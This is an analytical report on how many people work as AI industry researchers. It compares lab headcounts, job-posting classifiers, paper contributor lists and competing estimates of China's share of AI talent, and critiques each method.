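The figures are complete enough for a partial sum at the end of 2017 and another at the end of 2022.

| Laboratory | End of 2017 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 700 | 1,567 to 1,721 |
| OpenAI | 52 (for 2016) | 375 |
| Tencent AI Lab | 370 (undated) | 370 (undated) |
| Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, Microsoft Research, Baidu | Missing | Missing |
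| Anthropic | Not yet founded | Missing |
| **Sum** | **About 1,120** | **About 2,310 to 2,470** |

The sum roughly doubles in five years, growing about 16% a year. That rate depends almost entirely on DeepMind and OpenAI, because the figure for Tencent AI Lab has no date and the table repeats it unchanged. The rate also combines executives' statements with commercial data, which makes it less reliable.

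Most of the people in the headcount sums worked at laboratories that published relatively little. Cottier and colleagues rank 23 companies by the number of AI papers they published between 2010 and 2023. Microsoft and Google, whose research divisions are missing from the sums, rank highest, while DeepMind ranks 14th and OpenAI last. DeepMind rises to fifth and OpenAI to 15th when the ranking uses citations, so counting papers understates their importance to frontier research.

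Even with every row filled in, the table would leave out a large part of the industry. Sixteen of the 23 companies in the ranking, including IBM, Huawei, Intel, Alibaba, Amazon and Nvidia, are not among the eight laboratories. IBM published more AI papers than any company except Microsoft and Google. The ranking covers only well-known companies and leaves out thousands of start-ups, as well as banks and carmakers with a few researchers each.

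The white paper's estimate shows how much the missing laboratories could add. If its figure for Google already includes DeepMind, adding OpenAI to the low end of the estimate gives about 5,050 people in 2017. If it doesn't, adding DeepMind and OpenAI to the high end gives about 9,250. These totals are about 4.5 and 8.3 times the sum of 1,120. Both include IBM, which the sum does not, and some teams that did not work on AI, so the multiples are too high for the eight laboratories alone.

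The sums also overcount, because they include people who were not researchers. DeepMind's 700 employees included office staff as well as research scientists, and by January 2023 OpenAI had a popular product to run. Element AI's 2019 report implies about 5,150 conference authors in industry in 2018, roughly 4.6 times the 2017 sum, even though it counts only people who had published a paper.

Even complete staff lists for every central laboratory would miss researchers in product teams. A person who invents a new ranking method for a search engine meets the definition of an industry researcher but may not work in a laboratory.

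## Whether the sources separate researchers from engineers

Few of the published counts separate industry researchers from AI engineers. Element AI's 2020 report does, and it puts 1% of its pool in research roles. Tencent AI Lab divided its staff into doctorate holders and engineers, which is a different distinction. Most other totals mix researchers and engineers, so estimating the number of researchers requires a research share from another source. The right share depends on how the source of each total chose whom to count.

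### Four ways to draw the line

Analysts select people by occupation code, listed skills, job duties or authorship. These rules differ in how they treat a research engineer who devises new training methods and a data scientist at a bank, but only the engineer is an industry researcher.

| Rule | Does it include the research engineer? | Does it include the data scientist? |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation codes | Yes, but often as a software developer | Yes, with everyone else in the occupation |
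| Listed skills | Yes, if the profile or posting names an AI skill | Yes, on the same condition |
| Job duties | Yes | Only if the job involves building AI systems |
| Authorship | Only if the company publishes and names the person | Almost never |

Governments use occupation codes to sort the whole workforce into categories. In *The U.S. AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021) picked out 54 occupations whose members worked on AI or could do so with minor training. They counted everyone in each occupation, including 1.35 million software developers and 185,810 aircraft mechanics, who they thought could build or repair AI-enabled hardware. The total for 2018 was 14 million people, about 9% of American employment. CSET's earlier definition, used here, measured the potential supply of AI workers, and Gehlhaus and Mutis say that many of the people counted did not work on AI.

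One of the 54 occupations, "computer and information research scientists", had only 31,090 members, or 0.2% of the total. It is the closest count of researchers in these statistics, but it covers all of computer science and isn't limited to companies. It also misses researchers whom the Census Bureau classifies under software development. The bureau assigns codes mainly by job title, and Gehlhaus and Mutis warn that two people with the same title can be classified under different occupations.

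A search by skill has the opposite problem, because it covers every occupation but doesn't show what the person does. Toney and Flagg (2020), in *U.S. Demand for AI-Related Talent*, matched American job postings against a list of skills ranging from machine learning to "AI-adjacent" ones such as test automation. About 3 million of the 34 million postings in 2019 matched. At first the matches included every posting from the restaurant chain Panda Express, because Pandas is also the name of a data-analysis tool, and Toney and Flagg removed such errors by hand. Further cleaning would not separate research engineers from data scientists, since postings for both jobs may list machine learning and Python.

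### How CSET identifies AI development jobs

Rathinam and Kinoshita switched to using job duties for CSET's June 2026 study of AI development jobs. These jobs include both working on a model and writing the software around it.

Experts first read the titles and duties in 1,023 American job postings and labelled 230 of them as AI development jobs. They asked whether the job contributed directly to building AI systems and whether it required technical AI knowledge. A clear yes on contribution was enough, so a project manager on an AI team could count even if the job required no AI knowledge. A "maybe" on contribution was enough only if the job clearly required technical AI knowledge. This rule is looser than the written definition, which requires both contribution and knowledge.

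The team wanted far more examples than experts could label by hand, so it wrote over 60 rough rules. Some looked for keywords, such as the phrase "build machine learning pipelines", which counted for a posting being an AI development job, or the title "attorney", which counted against it. Others asked a language model about the posting. A program called Snorkel Flow compared where the rules agreed and disagreed, and gave each posting a provisional label. Rathinam and Kinoshita then trained a classifier on 50,000 postings labelled this way, and it gives a yes or no for any posting.

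For the test on 108 hand-labelled postings, they report an F1 score of 91.7%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

The F1 score for AI development jobs is 90.5%, based on a precision of 86.0% and a recall of 95.6%. The 91.7% also takes the other postings into account. It matches the share of all 108 postings that the classifier sorted correctly (99), and CSET called it "accuracy" in an earlier article. The difference between the two figures matters little compared with the small size of the test. The precision is based on 43 correct answers out of 50, so its 95% range runs from about 74% to 93%.

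The rarity of AI development jobs creates a bigger uncertainty. They made up 42% of the test postings but only about 0.3% of the 484.6 million postings the team later classified. If the classifier wrongly accepted one ordinary posting in a thousand, about 480,000 of the 1.6 million matches it found, or 30%, would be false. The test included only 63 ordinary postings, too few to detect an error rate that low.

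### From postings to 519,000 workers

To estimate how many people already held AI development jobs, Rathinam and Kinoshita went through the occupations one at a time:

**AI development workers = sum over occupations of (AI development share of postings × total employment)**

For example, if an occupation had 200,000 members and the 52% share found among postings for data scientists, it would contribute 104,000 people. Adding up all the occupations gave the American total of 519,000 for March 2026. CSET's earlier definition gave nearly 28 million, 54 times as many.

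The calculation assumes that AI development makes up the same share of jobs as of job postings within each occupation. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles, though they cite other labour studies that make similar assumptions. The assumption is likely to fail when AI jobs grow faster than the rest of an occupation. For example, an occupation might have 100,000 members, of whom 2,000 develop AI. Over a year, AI jobs grow by 40% and the other jobs by 2%, and employers also replace the 10% of each group who leave. With one posting for each hire, AI accounts for 1,000 of 12,760 postings, or 7.8%. The method would give an estimate of about 7,800 AI developers, nearly four times the true number.

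Postings also vary in how many hires they produce. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, point out that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or to none. They found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, while sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%. Those percentages describe what the companies were short of and would be a poor guide to the share of researchers already on staff.

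The results also give some reason for doubt. AI development accounted for about 0.8% of American postings in 2025 but only 0.3% of estimated employment. Either employers post more often for each worker in occupations with a lot of AI, or the calculation draws on older postings from years when AI's share was lower. Vice presidents of engineering and data managers also make up a large part of the estimated workforce, though they are not among the most common occupations in the postings. CSET plans to study whether this reflects a gap between the current workforce and the one employers want. The method could also produce this difference if companies advertise few senior jobs and a handful of postings determines the share for a large group of managers.

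Even if the 519,000 figure is right, it includes engineers as well as researchers. Data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine-learning engineers account for nearly 45% of the AI development postings, and only some people in these jobs invent methods. The figure is an upper limit on the number of American industry researchers in 2026, apart from those the method misses, and is probably much higher than the actual number.

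CSET's count is also from 2026, more than three years after the end of 2022, so it is useful here only for comparing definitions. LinkedIn counted more than 850,000 AI professionals in the United States in 2017. At most 61% of them can have met CSET's definition, unless the country had more AI developers in 2017 than in 2026 or CSET's method misses a large share of developers. Growth in the number of developers since 2017 would make the true percentage much lower.

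The 14 million for 2018 can't be divided by 54 to estimate the number of AI developers that year (about 260,000), because AI development took up a rising share of postings after 2010, so the ratio between the two definitions must have changed. The two broad totals aren't directly comparable either. CSET's earlier definition gives twice as many people in 2026 as in 2018, but the 2018 figure comes from a Census Bureau survey and the 2026 figure from online career profiles. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool*, CSET has also moved its public tracking tool to the new definition, and the tool's workforce data now start in January 2025.

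### Interface's three tiers

Interface separated its two technical tiers by the techniques people work with. The software and data professionals in Category 1 may use basic methods such as linear regression. The "AI Researchers & Engineers" in Category 2 develop, apply or research deep learning, which is based on large neural networks. Category 0 consists of the AI-curious.

The scheme works well for the research engineer, who belongs in Category 2, and the bank's data scientist, who belongs in Category 1. It works less well for an engineer who applies a published neural network to X-ray images, because that person is also in Category 2 despite inventing nothing. A company statistician who develops new methods outside deep learning would probably drop to Category 1. The line between the two upper categories therefore depends on the type of technology, not novelty.

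Interface had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, classify 1,000 profiles from each of 31 countries. The model wrote out its reasons, citing the person's skills, education and job titles, before choosing a category. It agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 test profiles, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Interface considers this good enough for overlapping and ambiguous profiles, and cites similar studies with accuracies of 58% to 83%.

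An error rate of that size can badly distort the count of a small group, because missed members and wrongly included ones cancel out only by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 profiles belong in Category 2. If the model correctly classifies 80 of them and wrongly adds 10% of the other 900, it counts 170 people, or 17% of the sample instead of 10%.

South Korea had the highest share in Category 2, at 27%, followed by Israel at 23% and Japan at 20%. In each of these countries, at least 73% of the AI talent pool did not work in deep learning. This is evidence that researchers make up a small share of any broad count, because they are only part of Category 2. But the national shares don't rank countries by their number of researchers. Interface suggests that the United States and Britain have lower shares partly because their mature industries have added more product managers and sales staff, which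 lowers the share without reducing the number of specialists.

### Contributor lists for large systems

Companies' papers about their most advanced systems are a more direct way to find people who did frontier research. Unlike a conference author count, the author list in one of these papers connects each person to one system, and some lists also state what each person did.

| System | Company and year | Authors | Others thanked by name | Groups thanked without names |
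|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | DeepMind, 2016 | 20 | 13 | The rest of the DeepMind team |
| GPT-3, a language model | OpenAI, 2020 | 31 | 16 | The infrastructure and supercomputing teams |
| LaMDA, a language model for conversation | Google, 2022 | 57 | 52 | None |

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) introduced AlphaGo. Its contribution statement divides the work into search, neural networks, evaluation, management and writing. Seventeen of the 20 authors worked on at least one of the three technical parts, and the other three managed or advised. The statement uses "designed and implemented" for both search and evaluation, so the same people invented the methods and wrote the code. Nobody could use the paper to divide this team into researchers and engineers, and the division may not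 have existed.

The split is clearer for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) credits six people only with making OpenAI's computing clusters run the largest models efficiently. Of the other 25 authors, five worked only on the writing and on fairness, human evaluation, misuse or policy. Excluding both groups would leave 20, but studying a model's biases produces new findings and so counts as research under the definition used here. The six cluster specialists may also have had to invent methods, since GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as any earlier language model of its type. The number of researchers among the authors is therefore between 20 and 31.

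*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) lists 57 authors for Google's LaMDA paper in its bibliography, and the acknowledgements in *LaMDA* (2022) list 52 more people who helped with the paper and the project. An author count would miss nearly half of these 109 people. Some of the 52 may have done research on the system, while others may have offered advice or approved a budget.

By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's list had grown to cover much of the company. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has headings for hardware correctness, legal work and communications, with 14 people under communications. It also shows how much research and engineering overlap. Of the 15 people under "optimization & architecture" for the main training effort, which sounds like research, seven also appear under "training run babysitting", the job of watching a run and fixing what goes wrong.

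The lists have become longer partly because companies credit more kinds of work. The increase from 20 authors in 2016 to 57 in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how fast research teams grew, especially as the three systems came from different companies. Some later lists omit roles. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), for example, lists its contributors in random order without stating what any of them did.

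An author list is most useful as a lower bound on the number of people who worked on a system, though not strictly on the number of researchers, because some authors did other work. It also falls far short of a laboratory's full staff. If DeepMind grew at a constant percentage rate from 70 people in mid-2014 to 350 in December 2016, it had about 170 when it submitted the AlphaGo paper in November 2015, and the paper's 20 authors were about 12% of them. The same method gives OpenAI about 160 people in May 2020, so the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors were about a fifth of its staff.

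Combining author lists from more systems would raise the lower bound, provided each person is counted only once. Ilya Sutskever, for example, appears on both the AlphaGo and GPT-3 papers. The three author lists in the table contain 108 entries and 107 different people. That is a firm minimum for those three projects, but it is almost useless as an estimate for an industry with thousands of researchers.

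### Whether to count engineers as research labour

Training large models requires people who keep the machines working. *OPT* (2022) describes how Meta trained a language model about the size of GPT-3 on 992 graphics chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, the team paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. The team also estimated that there were more than 70 automatic restarts, and it replaced over 100 servers.

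Some of the trouble came from the training method itself. At times the model's error began to rise uncontrollably. The team found that it could recover by going back to an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. Whoever found this fix was doing research while also operating the system.

Meta's experience supports counting such engineers as research labour. Leaving them out could also distort estimates of growth. If a laboratory starts with 100 researchers and 20 engineers and ends with 400 of each, the number of researchers grows fourfold while the total grows 6.7-fold. Engineers' share of the work probably did rise over the decade, since the AlphaGo statement has no category for cluster work and the GPT-4 list has several.

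There are good reasons not to add all AI engineers to the count. Most adapt known methods to a company's products, which is far from frontier research. Their numbers can jump when a laboratory starts selling a product, even if its research effort stays the same. A forecaster who counts them could then conclude that each researcher had become less productive, when the company had only hired people to serve its customers.

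Double counting is another risk. Models of AI progress often treat computing power as a separate input, and the price of rented computing already includes the wages of the people who maintain the machines. A laboratory that runs its own cluster has those people on its staff list, so counting them as research labour would make it appear to put in more research effort than a laboratory that rents the same computing from a cloud company.

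The best solution would be the separate counts that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, with one series for researchers, another for engineers who support experiments and training runs, and none for engineers who work only on deployment. A forecaster could then add the two series or weight them differently. No source has the data to do this across the industry for 2012 to 2022. CSET's duties-based method comes closest, but it puts training and deployment in the same category, and contributor lists separate researchers from engineers for only a few systems. For now, an estimate of industry researchers has to leave out support engineers, and many of the people it includes will have spent part of their time on engineering.

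## China's share of AI researchers

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI talent differ widely. LinkedIn's figure for 2017 is 2.6%, while MacroPolo's for 2022 is 47%. The estimates cover different groups of people and use different criteria for counting a researcher as Chinese. Analysts have used the country of the person's first degree, last degree or workplace, or the employer's home country.

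Suppose someone takes a first degree in Beijing, earns a doctorate in California and then joins Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing:

| Test | Country for this person | Where analysts have used it |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | China | MacroPolo's 29% for 2019 and 47% for 2022 |
| Last degree | United States | MacroPolo's figures on graduate schools |
| Place of work | China | LinkedIn's and Element AI's country totals |
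| Employer's headquarters | United States | MacroPolo's shares by institution |

Only the place of work and the employer matter for a count of industry researchers. Counting by place of work gives the number of researchers in China, while counting by the employer's headquarters gives the number employed by Chinese companies, wherever they work.

China's share of the same group of researchers depends heavily on whether they are counted by origin, graduate school or employer. MacroPolo estimated that 955 of 3,824 authors at NeurIPS 2018, or 25%, came from China. Of those, 35% had attended graduate school in China and 33% were at Chinese institutions, so China's share of all the authors was about 9% by graduate school and about 8% by employer. These two lower figures leave out foreigners at Chinese institutions, who were probably few. They are also based on only 69 authors whose careers MacroPolo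 looked up, so the 8% could easily be 5% or 11%.

The gap was even wider for that year's oral presentations. Ten of their 113 authors were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one.

The country where researchers earned their last degree predicts where they work better than the country where they earned their first. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024) reports that 90% of the 2022 authors who went to graduate school in China stayed there to work. Earlier students moved abroad more often. According to MacroPolo's *The Talent*, nearly half of the 2009 and 2010 winners of a Microsoft fellowship for doctorates at Chinese universities had worked overseas after graduating.

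### Tsinghua University's 18,232

In July 2018, a policy institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing published a broad count of AI talent. It put China's pool at 18,232 people at the end of 2017, according to Deng's *China's AI industry gets the most funding, but lags the US*. China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding* gives the other totals: 204,575 people worldwide, 28,536 in the United States, 17,384 in India and 9,441 in Germany. By these counts, China's share was 8.9% and the American share 13.9%. Synced's *New report says Chinese AI is rich in funding* (2018) gives 13.2% for the United States, which doesn't match the counts and is probably an error.

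The Tsinghua team identified top talent by H-index. A researcher with an H-index of 20 has 20 papers cited at least 20 times each. Synced reports that fewer than 1,000 people in China had a high H-index, and Deng puts China's top group at one-fifth the size of the American one. A researcher in the American pool was therefore about 3.2 times as likely to be in the top group as one in the Chinese pool.

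An H-index can only rise over a career, so it favours countries with older researchers. According to TechNode, LinkedIn's 2017 report found that 38.7% of China's AI staff had more than ten years' experience, compared with 71.5% in the United States. Some of the gap in top talent may therefore reflect age. The H-index is also a poor measure of company researchers who publish rarely.

The Tsinghua talent pool was spread unusually widely across countries. The top ten countries accounted for only 60% of it, and the American share was less than a third of the roughly 45% that LinkedIn found. This suggests a low bar for inclusion, which would bring in many people from countries rarely represented at leading conferences. The published totals, including the 18,232 for China, don't separate company staff from academics.

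The World Economic Forum's *China or America* (2017) compares 39,200 AI experts in China with 78,000 in the United States. Both numbers match Tencent's totals for all employees of AI start-ups, so the "experts" include office staff.

### The estimates side by side

Analytics India Magazine breaks down Element AI's conference authors for 2018 by country, with 2,525 in China and 10,295 in the United States.

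| Source and date | Whom it covers | Base | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, March 2017 | Technical AI staff with a profile, by location | 1.9 million | 2.6% | 45% |
| Tsinghua, end of 2017 | A broad AI talent pool | 204,575 | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| Element AI, 2018 | Conference authors, by location | 22,400 | 11.3% | 46% |
| MacroPolo, 2019 | NeurIPS authors, by employer | Sample of 675 | 10.6% | 59% |
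| MacroPolo, 2019 | NeurIPS authors, by first degree | Sample of 675 | 29% | 20% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | NeurIPS authors, by first degree | Sample of authors | 47% | 18% |

Excluding LinkedIn's, the estimates for 2017 to 2019 that don't assign people to countries by first degree put China's share between 8.9% and 11.3%. The estimate for NeurIPS 2018 is slightly lower, at about 8%. The choice of venue therefore had little effect on China's share in those years, but it moved the American share from 14% to 59% and so had a much larger effect on comparisons between the two countries. China had 64% as many people as the United States in the Tsinghua pool, 25% as many in Element AI's count and 18% as many at NeurIPS.

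### Why LinkedIn found so few people in China

LinkedIn counted one-seventeenth as many people in China as in the United States. If the ratio between the two countries had been the same as among Element AI's authors, LinkedIn would have counted about 208,000 people in China, and China's share would have been about 10%. Missing profiles could explain the whole difference between LinkedIn's 2.6% and the other estimates. This assumes that the ratio of engineers in China to engineers in the United States was the same as the ratio for published authors, which nobody has shown.

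A comparison with India also suggests that AI professionals in China were missing from LinkedIn. LinkedIn found three times as many AI professionals in India as in China, whereas the Tsinghua team found slightly more in China, and Element AI found 4.5 times as many authors in China as in India. Engineers in India who did not publish could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

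According to TechNode, LinkedIn is struggling with cultural and political issues in China, and its service is a poor fit for how people there manage their contacts. Of the people found on LinkedIn in China, 34.1% were in Beijing and 33.7% in Shanghai. Less than a third were in the rest of the country, including Shenzhen, where Huawei and Tencent have their headquarters.

Job advertisements show a different pattern. *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson et al., 2022), a CSET study, found that about 30% of Chinese postings for technical jobs were in Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen. Those postings cover many kinds of technical work, and AI jobs may be more concentrated in Beijing. The study collected postings from four job boards, including LinkedIn's Chinese site, but 95% came from 51Job, a domestic competitor, partly because some sites blocked automated collection better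 than others.

LinkedIn's Chinese pool probably also overrepresented staff of foreign companies. Quartz reports that half of the ten largest AI employers in China were American, and TechNode ranks Microsoft fourth and IBM sixth. These companies employed many engineers in China, but their staff also had more reason to keep a profile on an American site. An analyst who wants a count for Chinese companies would have to raise the 50,000 to account for missing profiles and then subtract the staff of foreign companies, but there is no published value for either correction.

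Counting by ethnicity would also have changed LinkedIn's result. People of Chinese origin made up 7.9% of its American pool, or about 67,000 people, more than the 50,000 it found in China. Including them would raise China's share from 2.6% to 6.2%. Counting by ethnic origin differs from counting by where people earned their first degree, because it includes people who grew up and studied in the United States.

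### Origin and workplace from 2019 to 2022

MacroPolo's two surveys can be used to compare researchers' origins and employers in two years and at two levels of selectivity. The original page shows the workplace shares only in charts, but *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, gives most of them in text. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) adds China's workplace shares for the broader, less selective group.

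| | All authors, 2019 | All authors, 2022 | Elite authors, 2019 | Elite authors, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 10% | 26% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | Below 8% | At most about 12% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 35% | 28% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 65% | 57% |

The elite authors are MacroPolo's "top 2%". Their entry of at most 12% comes from ITIF, which reports a rise of 4 percentage points from 2019. The chart did not label the 2019 share, but it was below 8%.

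China's share of AI researchers is 2.6 times as large in 2019 and 1.7 times as large in 2022 when researchers are counted by where they earned their first degree rather than where they work. The difference is 18 or 19 percentage points in both years, so the choice of method explains more of the spread in published estimates than missing LinkedIn profiles do. The share also depends on how selective the sample is. In 2022, the share of elite authors working in China was less than half the share of all authors working there.

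The workplace share rose for two reasons. More authors had studied in China, and more of those people worked there. Nearly everyone at a Chinese institution had taken a first degree in China, so one share roughly equals the product of two others:

**share working in China ≈ share with a first degree in China × portion of those people who work in China**

Sheehan and Zhuang report that 37% of the authors with a Chinese first degree were at Chinese institutions in 2019. Multiplying this by the 29% origin share gives 10.7%, almost exactly MacroPolo's 10.6%. For 2022, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which continues MacroPolo's tracker, reports 57% and a slightly revised origin share of 46%. Multiplying these gives 26%.

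The increases in the origin share and in the portion who worked in China contributed about equally to the growth in the workplace share. Either change alone would have raised the workplace share from 11% to about 17%, and together they multiplied it by nearly 2.5.

The 2022 figures differ between versions of the data. MacroPolo put 42% of the authors in the United States and 28% in China, while the Carnegie Endowment study gives 46% and 27%. The Carnegie study's 2025 shares are 34% for the United States and 41% for China, so China had overtaken the United States by then. Comparing the 2025 shares with MacroPolo's original 2022 shares would understate the American decline by 4 percentage points.

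The newer study has a much larger but less random sample. It traced more than 10,000 of 25,677 authors through the career histories they had entered on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The sample will underrepresent company researchers if they fill in their histories less fully than academics do.

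MacroPolo's 2020 study also switched methods, assigning employers to countries by headquarters but using people's physical location to report that 34% of the authors educated in China were still there. That figure is 3 points lower than the 37% that Sheehan and Zhuang give for Chinese institutions, although the count by location should be higher because it includes staff at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. The difference is about six people in the sample, and a different treatment of Hong Kong could account for it.

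### Who stayed in the United States

The rise in China's share could have come from researchers moving back from the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang tested this with MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 people, 100 of whom had taken a first degree in China and were doing research at American institutions that year. In late 2025, they looked up where each of the 100 was working.

| Affiliation in 2025 | People |
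|---|---|
| American companies | 41 |
| American universities, as professors | 40 |
| American institutions, as doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers | 6 |
| Chinese companies or universities | 10 |
| Institutions in other countries | 3 |

The estimate that 87% of this group stayed has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, before any correction for co-authors, but most of the group clearly stayed.

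The ten who moved to China were 1.5% of the full sample of 675, while the share of authors working in China rose by 17 percentage points from 2019 to 2022. Return migration can therefore explain very little of that rise. Most of it must have come from people who were not in the 2019 sample, including younger researchers who had never left China.

The study cannot measure how many Chinese students chose not to go to the United States, because it starts from people who were already there. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that this number had grown. The study also counts people without measuring the influence of those who returned. One of the ten returnees, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which later built the Kimi language models. Another also founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors.

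The follow-up also shows that many of the 87 moved from American universities to companies after 2019, and that more than half of the 41 now in companies work for seven of the largest American technology firms. These people are of Chinese origin, but they belong in a count of American industry researchers.

### Job postings and official figures

Another high percentage for China comes from job advertisements. Gehlhaus and colleagues collected 6.8 million distinct postings in the first half of 2021, and a classifier placed 31% of them in AI workforce occupations. The study used CSET's earlier definition of the AI workforce, which covers potential AI workers as well as actual ones.

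More than half of those 2.1 million postings were for non-technical jobs, such as purchasing agents and legal compliance officers. Narrower conditions reduce the number rapidly:

| Condition | Postings | Share of all 6.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Any occupation in the AI workforce | 2.1 million | 31% |
| Technical occupations | 955,000 | 14% |
| Technical occupations, with an AI keyword | 58,000 | 0.9% |
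| Computing and mathematical occupations, with an AI keyword | 36,000 | 0.5% |
| AI keyword and a mention of a PhD | About 800 | 0.01% |

The 58,000 figure is closer to a count of AI jobs, and CSET later used it to study where those jobs were, as described in its *Summary of Assessing China's AI Workforce*. Most of the jobs are still not research jobs. The most common keyword in engineering and other technical occupations outside computing was "robotics", which can describe someone who maintains factory machines.

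The same definition covered about 9% of American employment in 2018. Because the 31% for China is a share of job advertisements on four websites rather than of workers, the two figures don't show that China had three times the proportion of AI workers. Gehlhaus and colleagues warn against using most of their results for direct comparisons with the United States. They also found the classifier less reliable for non-technical jobs, which made up most of the 31%.

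The 800 postings that mention a PhD come closest to research jobs. The CSET team read about 100 of them and found that many asked for publications in good journals or conference proceedings. But 800 is not a headcount of industry researchers either, since some of the employers may have been universities and companies also hire researchers without doctorates. The team suspects that employers fill specialised posts through personal contacts and university partnerships, so many research jobs may never be advertised publicly. The postings also date from September 2016 to July 2021, which makes them unsuitable for estimating a single year's headcount.

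Chinese ministries have published figures on shortages rather than staff. A 2020 report from the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security put the shortage of AI workers at more than 5 million, with one worker for every ten that employers needed. Those two numbers imply a total supply:

**supply = 0.1 × demand, and demand − supply = 5 million, so supply ≈ 560,000**

The 560,000 figure is 11 times LinkedIn's total and 30 times Tsinghua's. It also appears to rest on old figures. TechNode found the same shortage of 5 million and the same one-to-ten ratio in a 2017 People's Daily article, which had taken them from 2016. Both numbers are unlikely to have stayed the same for four years in a fast-growing field, so 560,000 is not a usable estimate for 2020.

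The ministry's report agrees with the conference data on one point. It concludes, in a translation published by CSET, that the American job market still attracted most of China's highly qualified AI researchers. Among the 2019 NeurIPS authors educated in China, 56% were in the United States.

Gehlhaus and colleagues report that another 2020 study, by an agency of China's industry ministry, found 0.13 candidates for each opening in algorithm research and 0.17 for each opening in application development. The number of researchers can't be calculated from these ratios without the number of openings.

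### Researchers in Chinese companies

None of these sources gives a separate count of researchers at Chinese companies. The NeurIPS data give the number of authors at Chinese institutions for three years, and multiplying that number by an assumed industry share gives a rough estimate of how many worked at companies.

For 2018, the 33% of Chinese-born authors who were at Chinese institutions amount to about 315 people. For 2019, 10.6% of about 5,000 authors gives 530. For 2022, the number of authors must be estimated from the number of papers. NeurIPS had about 3.5 distinct authors per accepted paper in 2019 and 4.4 in 2025, so its 2,671 papers in 2022 had perhaps 9,300 to 11,800 authors. MacroPolo's 28% gives 2,600 to 3,300 at Chinese institutions.

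One possible estimate of industry's share of AI researchers in China is 23%, Element AI's figure for authors worldwide. This may be too high, because academic papers made up 92% of China's AI publications in 2018, according to the AI Index, leaving at most 8% for companies. But companies concentrate on leading conferences, so 8% may be too low.

| Year | Authors at Chinese institutions | In companies, at 8% | In companies, at 23% |
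|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 315 | 25 | 70 |
| 2019 | About 530 | 40 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2,600 to 3,300 | 210 to 260 | 600 to 760 |

These are authors at a single conference, so they are only a small part of the companies' research staff. Tencent AI Lab alone reported a technical staff of at least 370. The growth in the number of authors between 2019 and 2022 also overstates the growth of Chinese research, because NeurIPS roughly doubled in size. The rise in China's share by workplace, from 11% to 28%, is a better guide, although it mostly reflects universities. MIT Technology Review reports that three Chinese universities but only one Chinese company, Huawei, joined MacroPolo's list of leading institutions over those years.

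Element AI's wider set of conferences gives a larger number for 2018. Applying the same two industry shares to its 2,525 authors in China gives 200 to 580 company authors. The worldwide estimate of about 10,300 industry researchers assumes that half of them had a paper at those conferences. Under the same assumption, China had 400 to 1,160 industry researchers, or 4% to 11% of the total. Some of them worked for Microsoft and other foreign companies, so fewer worked for Chinese companies in China. Counting researchers at Chinese companies' laboratories abroad would offset part of that difference.

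Chinese companies were almost absent from the most selective level of AI research in the middle of the period. MacroPolo cites an analysis of the 2017 oral presentations in which 14% of authors were of Chinese origin but only 1% worked at Chinese institutions, including universities. The companies could still have employed many researchers whose work was not among these presentations.

Linear interpolation between MacroPolo's two surveys puts the share of researchers working in China at about 16% in 2020 and 22% in 2021. There is even less evidence for the years before 2017. MIT Technology Review cites MacroPolo's finding that the number of elite AI scholars of Chinese origin grew tenfold in the decade before 2019, but most of them had moved to the United States. Applying that growth rate to Chinese companies would count as their employees researchers who worked for Google or taught at American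 universities.

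## How far the counts disagree, and what yearly series they allow

Organisations' published totals for 2017 and 2018 range from under 10,000 people to 1.9 million, a difference of more than 190-fold. Each organisation chose its own definition of an "AI expert", and CSET pointed out in 2019 that the field had no commonly accepted one.

| Total | Date | Who is in it | How the organisation counted | Academics | Students |
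|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 (Element AI) | October 2017 | People active at AI conferences over seven years | Search of conference records | Yes | Yes |
| 22,064 (Element AI) | Early 2018 | People with a doctorate, AI terms and coding skills | LinkedIn search | Yes | Not doctoral students |
| 22,400 (Element AI) | 2018 | Authors at 21 conferences | Author count | Yes | Yes |
| At most 90,000 (Element AI) | Early 2018 | People who passed a looser version of the 22,064 search | LinkedIn search | Yes | Unclear |
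| 300,000 (Tencent) | December 2017 | Company staff and university members | Company databases and a university ranking | Yes | Over 70,000 postgraduates |
| 720,325 (Diffbot) | December 2018 | People with machine-learning skills | Software that reads web pages | Yes | Not stated |
| 1.9 million (LinkedIn) | March 2017 | Technical AI staff, broadly defined | Search of members' profiles | Not stated | Not stated |

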